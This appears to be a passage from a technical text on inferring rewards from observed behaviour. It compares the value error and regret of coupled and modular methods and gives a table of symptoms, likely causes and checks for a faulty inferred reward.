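Coupling reduced the error in state values by more than 90%, mainly because the modular method made large errors on the actions its own policy chose. The gains were largest when source data were scarce, as the theory predicts. But regret fell by less than 2%, so the simpler modular method may be adequate for an observer who only needs a good policy. There is more reason to use the coupled method when the observer needs to know how good the outcome will be.

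In the coupled-offset column, the reward error was more than three times the modular method's, yet the regret was slightly lower. Low regret in one new environment shows that the reward is good enough for decisions there, but the reward may still be inaccurate.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

When a reward fails the test, or looks suspicious before it, the pattern of the error often points to the cause.

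| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is high wherever the agent spends its time | The ratio still includes the visitation term | Average exp(βL) over the baseline's steps out of each state, which should give 1 |
| The reward resembles the value function | The assumed γ is too low, or the reward can depend on actions and the anchor is wrong | Refit with a higher γ, then test both rewards where the routes to valuable states have changed |
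| The reward alternates between classes of states, such as odd and even | The states form more than one linked class | Count the classes, then add recordings from an environment that links them |
| The reward changes with the penalty, but the fit stays equally good | The data don't determine the split, and the penalty is choosing it | Count the free constants, and compare the fits' predictions under new dynamics |
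| The reward changes with the baseline | The reward is relative to the baseline, or is state-only for one baseline and not the other | See whether q(x) + γV(y) − V(x) changes by (1/β) ln [b(y\|x)/b′(y\|x)] when b′ replaces b |
| Value gaps shrink as the environment gets noisier | State transitions mix the agent's choices with chance | Use action probabilities, and average V over a model of the transitions |
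| A new policy fails even in the original environment | The reward is accurate only near the learner's path, or the training algorithm failed | Train on a known reward with the same algorithm |
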